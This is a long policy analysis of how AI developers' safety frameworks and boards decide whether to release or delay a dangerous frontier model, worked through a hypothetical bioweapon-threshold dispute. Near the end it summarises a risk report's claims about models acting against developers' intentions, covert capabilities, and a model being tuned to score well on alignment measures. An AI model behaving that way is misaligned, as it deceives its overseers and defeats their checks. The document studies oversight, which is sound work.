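Microsoft scores the model high if it gives someone with a scientific or technical education meaningful help in developing and delivering a known biological weapon. Microsoft must then bring the score down to medium or low and confirm the lower score with new tests. If those tests are unfinished on day seven, nobody can honestly write the first part of the recommendation, and the safety team should get more time.

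Suppose instead that the new tests produce a medium score, which the safety team doesn't trust. The product head can argue that the model adds little to what people can already get from open-weight models, a comparison that Microsoft allows, and that its benefits outweigh the remaining risk. The executive officers or their delegates then approve or refuse the recommendation. Microsoft does not require the safety team's objection to accompany the recommendation, so the decision-maker might read only the case for release. The safety team could use the company's reporting channels, which allow anonymity and protect staff from retaliation, but Microsoft does not promise to hold the model back during an investigation.

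At Amazon, a model reaches the threshold when it would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy such a weapon. If senior leadership has not approved the safeguards by day seven, Amazon cannot deploy the model without breaking its framework, so the safety team has to persuade the leaders to withhold approval for four weeks. The framework does not specify whose view prevails if the Chief Security Officer agrees with the safety team and the senior vice-president agrees with the product head. If the leaders have already approved the safeguards, the safety team has to take its case to whoever makes the go/no-go decision, and the framework does not identify that person.

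## xAI, Meta and NVIDIA: how much their frameworks say about who decides

xAI, which makes the Grok models, promises to release a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable", but does not specify who determines this. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, identified its decision-makers by job title for the first time in April 2026. They are the Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk, who works under the Chief AI Officer. NVIDIA, best known for its chips, also has a framework, but who approves its riskiest models is unconfirmed.

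### Three kinds of thin framework

A GovAI researcher called Google's governance section "thin." The word could also describe many other frameworks, and it covers three faults, each needing a different fix.

Some companies' frameworks name no decision-maker. xAI's current framework (2026) uses the phrase "are determined to be acceptable" without saying who determines this, and Google's refers only to an "appropriate governance function". Each company needs to name who decides, because an outsider cannot tell from this wording whether the decision belongs to an executive, a committee or the team that built the model.

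Other companies describe the decision-maker only by rank. Under Meta's first framework (2025), "a leadership team" approved releases, and "senior-level decision-makers" approved the final assessment of how much a model would help an attacker. Amazon's framework similarly refers to "senior leadership". These phrases rule out a junior engineer but not the head of product, an ambiguity that job titles would remove.

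A company can also make someone responsible for a risk without giving that person the power to block a release. This fault is easy to miss because a title and a list of duties look like accountability. Under Meta's current framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the Director of Alignment and Risk "bears responsibility for executing the lifecycle of risk assessment and mitigation", but Meta does not state that the Director's refusal stops a release. Meta does name the officer who can approve a release, so its problem is much smaller than xAI's.

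### xAI's risk owners

A "risk owner" at xAI is someone responsible for reducing a risk before it causes harm. In all four versions of its framework, xAI includes the role without identifying any owner by job title or stating that an owner can stop a release.

xAI (2025) introduced the role in a draft of February 2025, which covered only future models not yet in development. The company wrote that "we intend to designate risk owners", for instance one each for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. This was only an intention, but a fairly concrete one, since an outsider could have asked xAI for three names.

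The finished Risk Management Framework from xAI (2025) came out on 20 August, three months later than promised. The sentence now read "we integrate the approach of designating risk owners", without the three example areas. It is hard to see what would break this promise, even though the present tense sounds firmer, because a company could integrate an approach without appointing anyone.

On 30 December, xAI (2025) replaced that text with a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework written to comply with California's SB 53. It gave risk owners more duties, including "periodic audits to enforce framework implementation". The design was flawed because the people responsible for reducing a risk would have audited their own work, but the duty gave them a reason to demand evidence from other teams. The current version, in effect since 30 June 2026, drops the audits and mentions risk owners only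 in its section on incidents.

| | February 2025 (draft) | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk owners | "we intend to designate" them, with three example areas | "we integrate the approach of designating" them, with no areas | Same, plus audits and monitoring for incidents | Monitoring for incidents, but no audits |
| Biological test for release | Benchmarks with placeholder scores | Model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Same as August | No published number |
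| Rule for release | Safeguards are adequate "only if" scores are within thresholds | xAI "will also balance various factors" | Same as August, plus reviews before deployment | xAI "will only proceed" if risks are acceptable |
| Shutting down a system that makes a catastrophe more likely | xAI "would" do it | xAI "may" do it | xAI "may" do it | xAI "may" do it |

xAI's release rule has become stricter since 2025. The August and December 2025 versions of its framework allowed that the benefits of a release might outweigh a bad benchmark score. xAI now treats its evaluations as "a precondition for release" and promises to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable. The new rule imposes a duty and closely follows Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, which also leaves open who decides.

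At the same time, xAI removed the published numbers that outsiders could have used to check its decisions. It writes that its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". Such a judgement may well be better than a crude cut-off of one answer in twenty, but relying on it makes it more important who decides.

xAI's two-sentence governance section does not clarify who decides. xAI states that it has internal practices to "ensure the implementation of the processes" in the framework, which is almost the wording of SB 53. But the statute requires a description of those practices, and apart from mentioning risk management and legal and compliance reviews, xAI mostly just confirms that they exist.

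### Which company runs Grok

xAI merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, in early 2026. According to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026), SpaceX's share filing in May described xAI as a subsidiary and listed California's frontier AI law among its regulatory risks. In early July xAI took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported, and Grok now operates under that name.

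xAI LLC issued the current framework, which took effect a week before the name change. No later version under the new name is known.

The new name may not matter much, since a company's promises still apply after it changes its name. The merger could matter more, because the framework does not mention SpaceX. If a SpaceX executive ordered a release that xAI's own staff wanted to delay, the framework would not show whether that executive had the authority to do so. xAI could settle this by stating whether anyone at the parent company can approve or stop a model.

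### The test case at xAI

The safety team would first have to show that the model had crossed a threshold. The August and December 2025 versions required a model to answer fewer than one in twenty of the restricted biology and chemistry questions in xAI's internal test, so a model that answered one in ten would have failed. The June 2026 version mentions thresholds and "risk tiers" but publishes none for biology, so the team would have to rely on whatever xAI uses internally.

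If everyone agrees that the model has crossed the threshold, the safety team's best argument is that nobody has yet determined the risks to be acceptable. Until somebody does, xAI cannot release the model without breaking a clear promise. The four-week delay also fits one of the measures xAI lists for such cases, repeating the whole process of identifying, analysing and accepting the risks. But xAI says only that it "may" take that measure, and it does not specify who can order it.

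The product head could respond by supplying the missing determination, signing a memo on day six that found the risks acceptable with a suitable margin of safety. The safety team could dispute the memo's reasoning, but it could not show from the framework that the wrong person had signed. Musk, a committee or the safety team itself could make the determination instead. If the safety team made it, the team would get its four weeks.

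Whether the risk owner would help depends on who holds the role. xAI's owner for biological risk could well be the product head. A safety researcher in the role could fairly argue that the duty of "proactively mitigating identified risks" includes asking for a delay, but xAI does not give the owner the power to impose one.

The legal and compliance reviewers might also object to a release with no determination behind it. They would have good grounds, because their job includes checking that risk management follows the framework. However, xAI does not state that their objection would hold the model back, and they would have less to object to once a memo existed.

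As a compromise, xAI may also limit a model's full functionality to trusted partners and government agencies, and could do so for four weeks while the tests continued. This might satisfy both sides, but again the framework does not show who could choose it if they disagreed. xAI would delay the release if nobody accepted the risk, and would probably go ahead if anyone with enough standing inside the company did.

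### How evaluation results reach Meta's two officers

Meta adopted version 2 of its framework on 7 April 2026. In the change log it wrote that it had named the two officers as "responsible decision-makers". A decision passes through three stages:

1. Staff evaluate the model, typically before adding safeguards. The Chief AI Officer *and* the Director of Alignment and Risk then rate it as moderate or lower, high, or critical.
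2. Staff add safeguards and assess the residual risk. The relevant research or product teams review that assessment, with reviewers from several disciplines "as needed".
3. The Chief AI Officer *or* the Director asks for more testing, requires more safeguards or approves the model.

The earlier wording of the third stage would let the Director approve a model alone, but under a later passage on accountability, deployment goes ahead "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". The safest reading is that every release needs the Chief AI Officer's approval, while the Director can send a model back for more work unless the Chief AI Officer disagrees.

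Alexandr Wang became Chief AI Officer in June 2025. By August he was overseeing thousands of engineers and scientists, according to Fortune (2025). The officer who approves Meta's models therefore also runs the organisation that builds them. He supervises the Director and must ensure that the Director has enough staff, money and computing power. The Director may be independent of the product teams, but is not independent of Wang. Meta has not signed the EU Code, so it is not bound by the Code's separation of monitoring a risk from running the business.

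Meta also requires a risk review for every new launch across the company, and the review must show that the risks "are sufficiently mitigated". This could be a second barrier to release, but Meta does not say who conducts the review or what happens if the reviewers are not satisfied.

The 2026 revision gave the two officers more to decide. In the first framework, a model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Now a model can reach the high level, and in some cases the critical one, if it could "substantially contribute to" such a scenario, so more models should qualify. Meta also relabelled the consequences, changing "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" at the critical level and "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" at the high level.

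For models rated high risk, the change is smaller than it sounds, because the first framework already asked staff to reduce the risk to moderate. The change is larger at the critical level, where Meta used to promise to pause development while it investigated and now allows development to continue if the officers are satisfied with the safeguards. Identifying the officers was an improvement, and Meta did so at the same time as it gave their judgement more weight.

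Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the new framework and described the testing of Muse Spark, a model released at about the same time. Meta reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured, but did not say which of the two officers had approved the model.

### The test case at Meta

If the model would help small groups with little or moderate skill carry out complex biological work, Meta would rate it high and could not deploy it externally without "strong additional evidence" that the safeguards withstand attack. For example, Meta expects such a model to refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40% of the time under a typical set of attacks.

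The product head may point out that the model passes. The safety team can reply that a 40% standard could let more than half of the attacks succeed, and that Meta allows itself to raise the standard for more capable models. If Wang wants the delay, the model waits. If he sides with the product head and the Director sides with the safety team, Wang almost certainly prevails, since his approval is enough under either passage and he is the Director's superior.

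The Director has a better chance earlier, when the two officers rate the model together. Meta has no rule for a disagreement at that stage. But for cybersecurity, Meta provisionally rates a model high if it does well on simple tests, and will not deploy it until harder tests are complete. A rule like this favours caution whoever is in charge. If Meta extended it to biology, the safety team would get its four weeks whenever the harder tests needed that long.

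The product head might propose a trial on a small percentage of users instead. Meta calls this a controlled deployment and requires a preliminary assessment before the trial if the model is likely to be more capable than its predecessors in a dangerous area. Even a small percentage of Facebook's users is a large number of people, and Meta sets no maximum percentage.

### NVIDIA

METR lists NVIDIA's framework under the title *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*. It is unconfirmed who may approve an NVIDIA model at each level of assessed risk, or whether NVIDIA has a later version written for SB 53. Its framework therefore cannot be confidently placed among the three kinds of thin framework, and the outcome of the test case at NVIDIA is uncertain.

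Tying authority to assessed risk is generally sensible. Engineers can approve routine models, which leaves senior people time for the dangerous ones. The weak point is the assessment, because whoever scores a model also determines who will judge it. In the test case, a product team that scored its own model one level too low could keep it from the only people able to refuse it. At Meta, the two officers who decide on release also assign the rating, which reduces this danger. At NVIDIA, who assigns the score matters as much as who approves the highest-scoring models.

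### Do a few people decide anyway?

A defender of these frameworks could say that their wording hardly matters. In a small or fast-changing company, a few people make every important decision, employees know who they are, and a chart of responsibilities would be out of date within months. On this view, Musk will decide whether a dangerous Grok model is released, whatever xAI publishes about risk owners.

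A company's size is a poor excuse for not saying who decides. Cohere, which is much smaller than Meta or NVIDIA, names its chief scientist as the decision-maker. If only a few people make decisions, it should take only a sentence or two to identify them. xAI is also no longer a small independent company, since it belongs to SpaceX.

Rapid change is a better excuse, but it didn't stop Meta from publishing the two officers' titles in April 2026. Wang and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had rebuilt the company's AI team "from the ground up", according to Fortune (2026), and Zuckerberg had created another AI unit the month before.

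At xAI, turnover makes a written rule more necessary. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* described a letter in which SOC Investment Group complained that SpaceX's filing left out a March post by Musk. He had written, after a series of staff departures, that xAI was "being rebuilt from the foundations up". When people leave, a company can lose its unwritten understanding of who may stop a release. Without a written rule, a new safety lead would have to ask who has that authority, possibly during a dispute seven days before a release.

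A written framework can't guarantee that a powerful founder will follow it. If Zuckerberg badly wanted to release a model, Wang might not be able to block it for long, despite his formal authority. But a company whose chief executive makes the decision can say so in writing, as OpenAI did. xAI could do the same without reducing Musk's power, and outsiders would then know whom to ask when a release went wrong.

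## Checking what the board can see, approve or reverse

A company's directors normally have authority over its chief executive, so a board that learned of a dangerous model in time could order a delay even if the company's framework didn't mention directors. A board power written into the framework makes a delay more likely, because it gives directors notice of the model, a document to approve or a recognised way to halt the launch.

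Among Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, only OpenAI has publicly accepted that a board committee can halt any release. Anthropic's directors usually learn of a decision after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made it. The other five companies promise their boards less than Anthropic does.

### Five degrees of power

The table runs from the weakest power to the strongest.

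| Power | What it would do in the test case | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing afterwards | Directors can criticise a release that has already happened | Anthropic's officers send the board their decision on each Risk Report |
| Receiving regular reports | Directors learn of the dispute if a report happens to fall within the seven days | Anthropic briefs its trustees on model training and evaluations |
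| Being consulted | Directors can argue for the delay, and management can ignore them | Anthropic consults its board on the choice of outside reviewers |
| Having to approve | The model waits until the directors agree | Anthropic's trustees must approve the outside reviewers, though not ordinary releases |
| Reversing or halting | Directors can impose the four-week delay themselves | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) |

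The top two powers are closer in strength than their order suggests. A board whose approval is required can stop a release by doing nothing, while a board that can only reverse a release has to find out about it, meet and vote before day seven to keep the model from the public. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't take back instructions that a user has already copied.

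### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, according to the company's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. It holds a special class of shares that pay nothing and exist mainly to elect and remove directors. The trust could at first choose one of Anthropic's five directors, and that number was to rise in stages to three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). It can now choose four of seven.

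*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), lists the company's directors in early October, shortly before it went public. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat was vacant. The other directors were Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, its president and the chair of the board; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected.

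That vacancy could have decided the test case because, according to loops, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties on the board. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay the release and the other three had not, he could have confirmed a release he had approved himself. It is unconfirmed whether the trust has since filled the seat, or whether the company kept the tie-break after its stock market listing.

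On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that the trust could still appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The co-founders' company controls the election of the other three.

The trust's majority may be less secure than those numbers suggest. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October share filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Before the filing, loops had found nothing in the company's certificate of incorporation that let other shareholders overrule the trust, and supposed that any such provision must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. If Mowshowitz is right, trustees who angered both the founders and the employees could be overruled even though they choose most of the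 board.

### What the trust can do about a release

The trust gained its clearest safety powers in April 2026, when Anthropic amended its framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires management to brief the trustees regularly on model training, capability evaluations, safeguards and risk analyses. If the trustees ask for an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report, the company must carry one out, in public or in private. The trustees must also approve the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

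The power over reviewers is valuable because a company that chooses its own might choose lenient ones. But the review normally comes too late to affect the decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, usually after the two officers have approved it, and Anthropic then asks for comments within 30 days. The company hopes eventually to have outside reviews finished before the board and the trust examine a report. That would help the trustees a good deal, but only with decisions that can wait for the report.

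The policy does not let the trust approve or stop a release, except where a Risk Report relies heavily on rivals' risks. In the test case, the trustees could order an outside review of the biological evidence, but the company could release the model before the review was finished.

The trust could also remove the directors it elected and choose others who favour a delay, who could then instruct the chief executive. But finding willing replacements in a week would be hard, and dismissing directors is an extreme response to a dispute over four weeks.

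The trust may have other powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss magazine's translation of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can block important company decisions under terms Anthropic has not disclosed. Those decisions might include model releases, but they could equally be mergers or charter changes. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he didn't think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model.

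Anthropic's directors also receive quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, and prompt notice when the company substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk. If someone released a model without the RSO's approval, an employee could therefore bring the release to the board's attention, but the company would have to investigate first.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell, according to a Reuters article in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The Responsible Scaling Policy assigns duties to the whole board and does not mention the committee, so it is unclear whether these two directors get more information than the other directors, or get it sooner.

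### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its commercial business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls the company and owns 26% of it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had reviewed the plan, and OpenAI made commitments to them about how the new structure would work.

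Under its memorandum with California's attorney general, the OpenAI foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. The foundation board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a release. Stokel-Walker reported that it can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds.

The committee's power is unusually strong because it can hold back a model even if it accepts that the model passes every test in the Preparedness Framework. It doesn't have to prove that anyone broke the framework, which may be difficult when the dispute is over whether OpenAI's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. The power is also harder for OpenAI to drop than a promise in its own policy, because it comes from an agreement with a state official.

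The Delaware undertakings require the commercial company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions. In the test case, a director could not properly justify a vote for release by citing the cost of a four-week delay. The director could still argue that the model's benefits to the public outweighed the risk, and outsiders would struggle to tell which argument had persuaded the board.

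Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He serves only on the foundation's board, so he is not a director of the business he may need to stop. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, its other members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote. The committee's full membership in December 2026 is unconfirmed, including whether Christiano sits on it.

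The committee's main weakness is that OpenAI's framework does not guarantee it will hear about a dispute in time. The committee can require reports, but before a release, leadership does not have to tell directors that it has rejected the Safety Advisory Group's advice. However, OpenAI announced in September 2024 that leadership would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a launch until its concerns were resolved. If that practice continues, Kolter should see the test-case model before day seven. The briefing is less certain to include the advice that leadership rejected.

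### The OpenAI Ireland board, and what "presented" means

The directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, who oversee systemic risk for EU purposes, might in principle be able to keep a model off the European market while OpenAI sold it elsewhere. OpenAI does not say that they can, and it does not promise to notify them of a release or of an objection by the Safety Advisory Group. A parent company can also usually replace its subsidiary's directors. The Irish board gives the EU's AI Office a definite group of people to question, but it is doubtful that the safety team in San Francisco could get four more weeks by appealing to it.

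OpenAI also promises that material updates to its Frontier Governance Framework "will be presented" to the Irish directors and the SSC "for oversight". This probably does not mean that they must approve the updates, because management can present a change to directors, hear their objections and adopt it anyway.

The surrounding text supports this reading. The passage is headed "Update and approval process" but does not name anyone who must approve updates. It lists who may propose an update and assigns the legal department to oversee the process and decide which updates are necessary. OpenAI also does not specify that updates must be presented before they take effect. The SSC could perhaps use its power over safety procedures to undo a change it disliked, but that power comes from the California memorandum, not the Frontier Governance Framework. Replacing "presented to" with "approved by"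 would make it clear that approval is required.

### Google's AGI Futures Council

The AGI Futures Council consists of senior Google managers and members of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Google said in February 2026 that the council gives the board and management "perspectives and recommendations" on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence. Its topics include safety and security priorities, scientific projects, the spread of AI's benefits, and national and international standards.

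The council therefore ranks low on the scale, somewhere between regular reports and consultation. It deals with strategy, and Google distinguishes it from the forums that review particular launches. A director who sits on it might learn enough to ask good questions about a biological threshold, but no procedure Google has published would send the test-case model to the council in its last week.

The council is also a poor substitute for a board committee because managers who want a release would sit beside the directors who are supposed to scrutinise it. Google's framework does not mention the council.

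### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

Of these four companies, only Microsoft clearly includes the board in its published rules. It does not say which directors oversee the framework, how often, or whether they see a particular model before its release.

Executives are the highest approvers in Amazon's and Meta's rules for approving a dangerous model, and xAI's governance section doesn't mention a board. It is also unclear whether xAI's directors or SpaceX's would be responsible.

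| Company | Strongest published board power over one release | Must directors hear of it before the release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The SSC can halt it, and the board can reverse the decision | Not under the framework |
| Anthropic | The board and the LTBT must approve the Risk Report if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Only in that case |
| Microsoft | General oversight of the framework | No |
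| Google | None; the AGI Futures Council advises on long-term questions | No |
| Amazon | None | No |
| Meta | None | No |
| xAI | None | No |

Large public companies usually divide risk oversight among board committees, and some of that work may include AI. It is unconfirmed which committee, if any, reviews frontier releases at Amazon, Meta and SpaceX. Even a committee charter would be unlikely to settle the test case. If a charter assigns "technology risk" to an audit committee that meets every quarter, its members can ask about that risk, but nobody has to show them a dangerous model seven days before its launch.

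### Would the directors be able to use their powers?

Directors need to be independent enough to refuse. The LTBT's trustees do well on this point. They hold no shares, as Anthropic repeated when Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined them in July 2026. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. But the founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

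Because a trust run by independent trustees controls most of the board's seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, an executive, on that committee, which makes it easier for her to influence who becomes a director.

At OpenAI, many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for such people "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Kolter's separation from the business removes part of this concern. The foundation's 26% stake is a subtler problem, since even a director who sits only on the foundation's board helps run a charity whose wealth depends on OpenAI's success.

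Technical knowledge on the board matters because management will usually know far more about the model. Kolter's research includes attacks that defeat models' safeguards, so he could question a claim that testers had found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has no comparable AI specialist, but Narasimhan, who trained as a doctor and runs a drug company, may understand a biological threshold better than most software executives would.

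The LTBT's expertise is broader. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, works in global health. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, became a trustee in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). He should be able to judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for general good governance rather than AI safety. That criticism has some force if the trustees must judge a model themselves, but less if they use their new power to bring in qualified outside reviewers.

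How much time directors have may matter more than their expertise. A board that meets every quarter can't intervene in a seven-day dispute unless someone calls a special meeting, and the people with the most information may want to avoid one. Companies could easily fix this by requiring management to send a safety adviser's written objection to a board committee, then wait five working days before going ahead. None of the seven companies has published such a rule.

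A founder who controls the company can defeat all these arrangements. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta through shares that carry extra votes, so a director who stopped a release against his wishes could lose their seat at the next election. The LTBT protects most of Anthropic's directors from that threat, since the founders do not elect them. Once most of the founders have left and their special votes have ended, Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

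### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had nearly all the formal power a board can have in 2023. It governed a nonprofit that controlled the business, and investors could not vote its members out. On 17 November it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, many of them for jobs offered by Microsoft, the largest investor. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

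The directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the dismissal last, because the company's value depended on people who were free to leave. A board in that position has to persuade the staff and investors as well as win the vote. These directors had given the public very little explanation, which probably made persuasion harder.

The episode is weaker evidence about releases than people sometimes suggest. An independent review found that the board dismissed the chief executive because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, and no particular model was waiting for approval. Removing a popular chief executive is also much more drastic than asking for a four-week delay. Employees who would resign over a dismissal might accept a delay, especially if their safety colleagues had requested it. A board that can only replace the chief executive may tolerate a bad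 decision because the remedy looks worse. This is a good reason to give directors a specific power to halt a release, as OpenAI has since done.

The same reasoning points to a weakness at Anthropic. The LTBT's greatest power is to remove directors, which is closer to what OpenAI's board did in 2023 than to delaying a release. If the trustees replaced directors over one release, the founders and employees could object together and, on Mowshowitz's reading of the share filing, might be able to overrule the trust by vote. OpenAI's employees prevailed without such a vote by threatening to leave.

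Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. ChatGPT had not crossed a biological threshold, and OpenAI did not expect it to become so popular. But directors cannot approve, delay or block a release they learn about only afterwards, whatever powers they have on paper.

### Has a board ever stopped a release?

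No board at these seven companies is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a frontier model. The closest cases are Anthropic's November pause, OpenAI's August pause in work on Astra and Google's decision to withhold Gemini 4 Argon. Directors may have approved or demanded any of these steps, but the companies have not said so.

The lack of a case is only weak evidence that boards never intervene. If Kolter's committee asked for another month of tests and leadership agreed, the public might see only a later launch date, and OpenAI would have little reason to explain it. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is "really hard to know how well a company is governed" when companies have to publish so little. OpenAI could show whether the SSC intervenes by publishing each year how many releases the committee reviewed beforehand and how many it delayed.

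## Checking what must be written down before and after a decision

Directors, regulators and investigators often review a release decision after it has been made, when their best evidence is what people wrote at the time. A usable decision record contains the five items already listed as the minimum (evidence, recommendation, dissent, decision and reasons), plus a name and a date. None of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI is known to require all seven items for every release. Anthropic comes closest, but mainly for its periodic Risk Reports and not for the releases between them.

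If a record includes the evidence but no recommendation, an investigator can see what the experts knew but not what they advised. If the reasons are missing, the investigator can't tell whether the decision-maker weighed a warning or never read it. The date shows whether the safeguards tests finished before the approval. The record also needs the decision-maker's name, because "the company decided" doesn't identify who approved the release.

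The timing of the record also matters. A chief executive who gives reasons on day six does so before knowing how the release will turn out. One who waits six months, until after an attack, may sincerely remember a better argument than the one that led to the decision.

### Why a system card is not a decision record

A developer publishes a system card with a new model to describe the model's abilities, test results and safeguards. The card can supply much of the evidence for a decision record. But the company has usually already chosen to release the model when it writes the card, and it need not include what the safety staff recommended or who disagreed.

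In November 2026, Anthropic made two different statements, a day apart, about a threshold for AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it did not consider that the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." The next day, it told investors in a securities filing that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold", based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) compares the two statements in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* and points out that both can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

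Someone who read only the system card would not have learned of the determination. The filing attributes it to "we", so an investigator would still need to find out who made it, on which day, and whether the people who approved the system card knew about it. The wording also matters because Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed this threshold, and a determination about future models does not clearly trigger that duty.

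OpenAI's August statements about Astra had a similar gap. It is unconfirmed whether Google's October safety report on Gemini 4 Argon identifies who decided to withhold the model or mentions any objection.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports and their predecessors

Anthropic added Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports in October 2024 to give decision-makers all the available evidence at once. In February 2026 it moved to a single Risk Report.

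A Risk Report must cover more than the earlier pair did. For each danger, Anthropic must analyse the risk that remains after safeguards and acknowledge a significant risk even if its own contribution looks small beside that of rivals' models. It must then explain "whether, and if so why" it believes the benefits justify the risks, which is the closest the report comes to a statement of reasons.

Anthropic must also report noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report, including temporary lapses, and any goals it missed in its published plan for improving safety. If it began using an important new model inside the company between reports, it must discuss how it made that decision and whether the decision still looks reasonable given what it has learned since. Few companies promise to reassess their own decisions like this. The weaknesses are that Anthropic judges itself and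 that the duty to reassess decisions doesn't cover public releases.

Anthropic may redact the public version of the report for legal reasons, to protect trade secrets, privacy or public safety, or for other reasons. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose that each redaction exists, and it aims to justify each one briefly. At least 200 employees must receive the unredacted final report. Before July, all staff with regular clearance received it, but Anthropic decided that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Sharing the report with 200 people still makes it hard to misrepresent its contents later. However, the policy does not specify which employees receive the report, and it entitles them to see only the report, not the internal criticism of it.

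Anthropic went further than this on its first attempt, publishing its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) with separate reviews by an internal stress-testing team and by METR. Both reviewers could read all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked them whether the redactions were appropriate. It planned something similar for its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. The current policy does not require Anthropic to publish its own staff's objections.

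### What the August 2026 Risk Report records

Anthropic's August report is 186 pages long, according to Mowshowitz's detailed commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. The report's reasoning is unusually easy to follow. In the chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, Anthropic makes eight numbered claims and says how confident it is in many of them. For example, it says that its models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed.

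Anthropic concluded from these claims that the risk was very low, but rated it one level higher, as low, because it was uncertain about the argument. A later investigator could therefore separate what the evidence seemed to show from the margin Anthropic added for caution.

The numbering also helps critics identify exactly which claim they reject. Mowshowitz broadly accepts the claim about pervasive misalignment but rejects the claim that Anthropic's list of threats is sufficient, partly because the list omits harm that an AI causes incidentally while pursuing something else. If such harm occurred, readers could tell from the report which claim had failed.

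Less is documented about who decided. It is unconfirmed whether the published text names the two officers who had to approve it or reproduces any employee's objection. The report also covers "Model 2", a model somewhat more capable than any Anthropic had released, which the company planned to use only internally. Mowshowitz suggests several reasons for this, such as specialisation or danger, but does not cite one from Anthropic.

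The report does include one critical review, written by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, it raises a concern he shares, that a company that knows how it will measure alignment may improve the measured results more than the model. Publishing the criticism was a good idea, but a review by one of Anthropic's own models can't replace a written objection from an employee who could later answer questions about it.

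Human disagreement came from outside Anthropic, almost three months later. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Such dissent is useful to record because it accepts the conclusion about risk but disputes one underlying finding.

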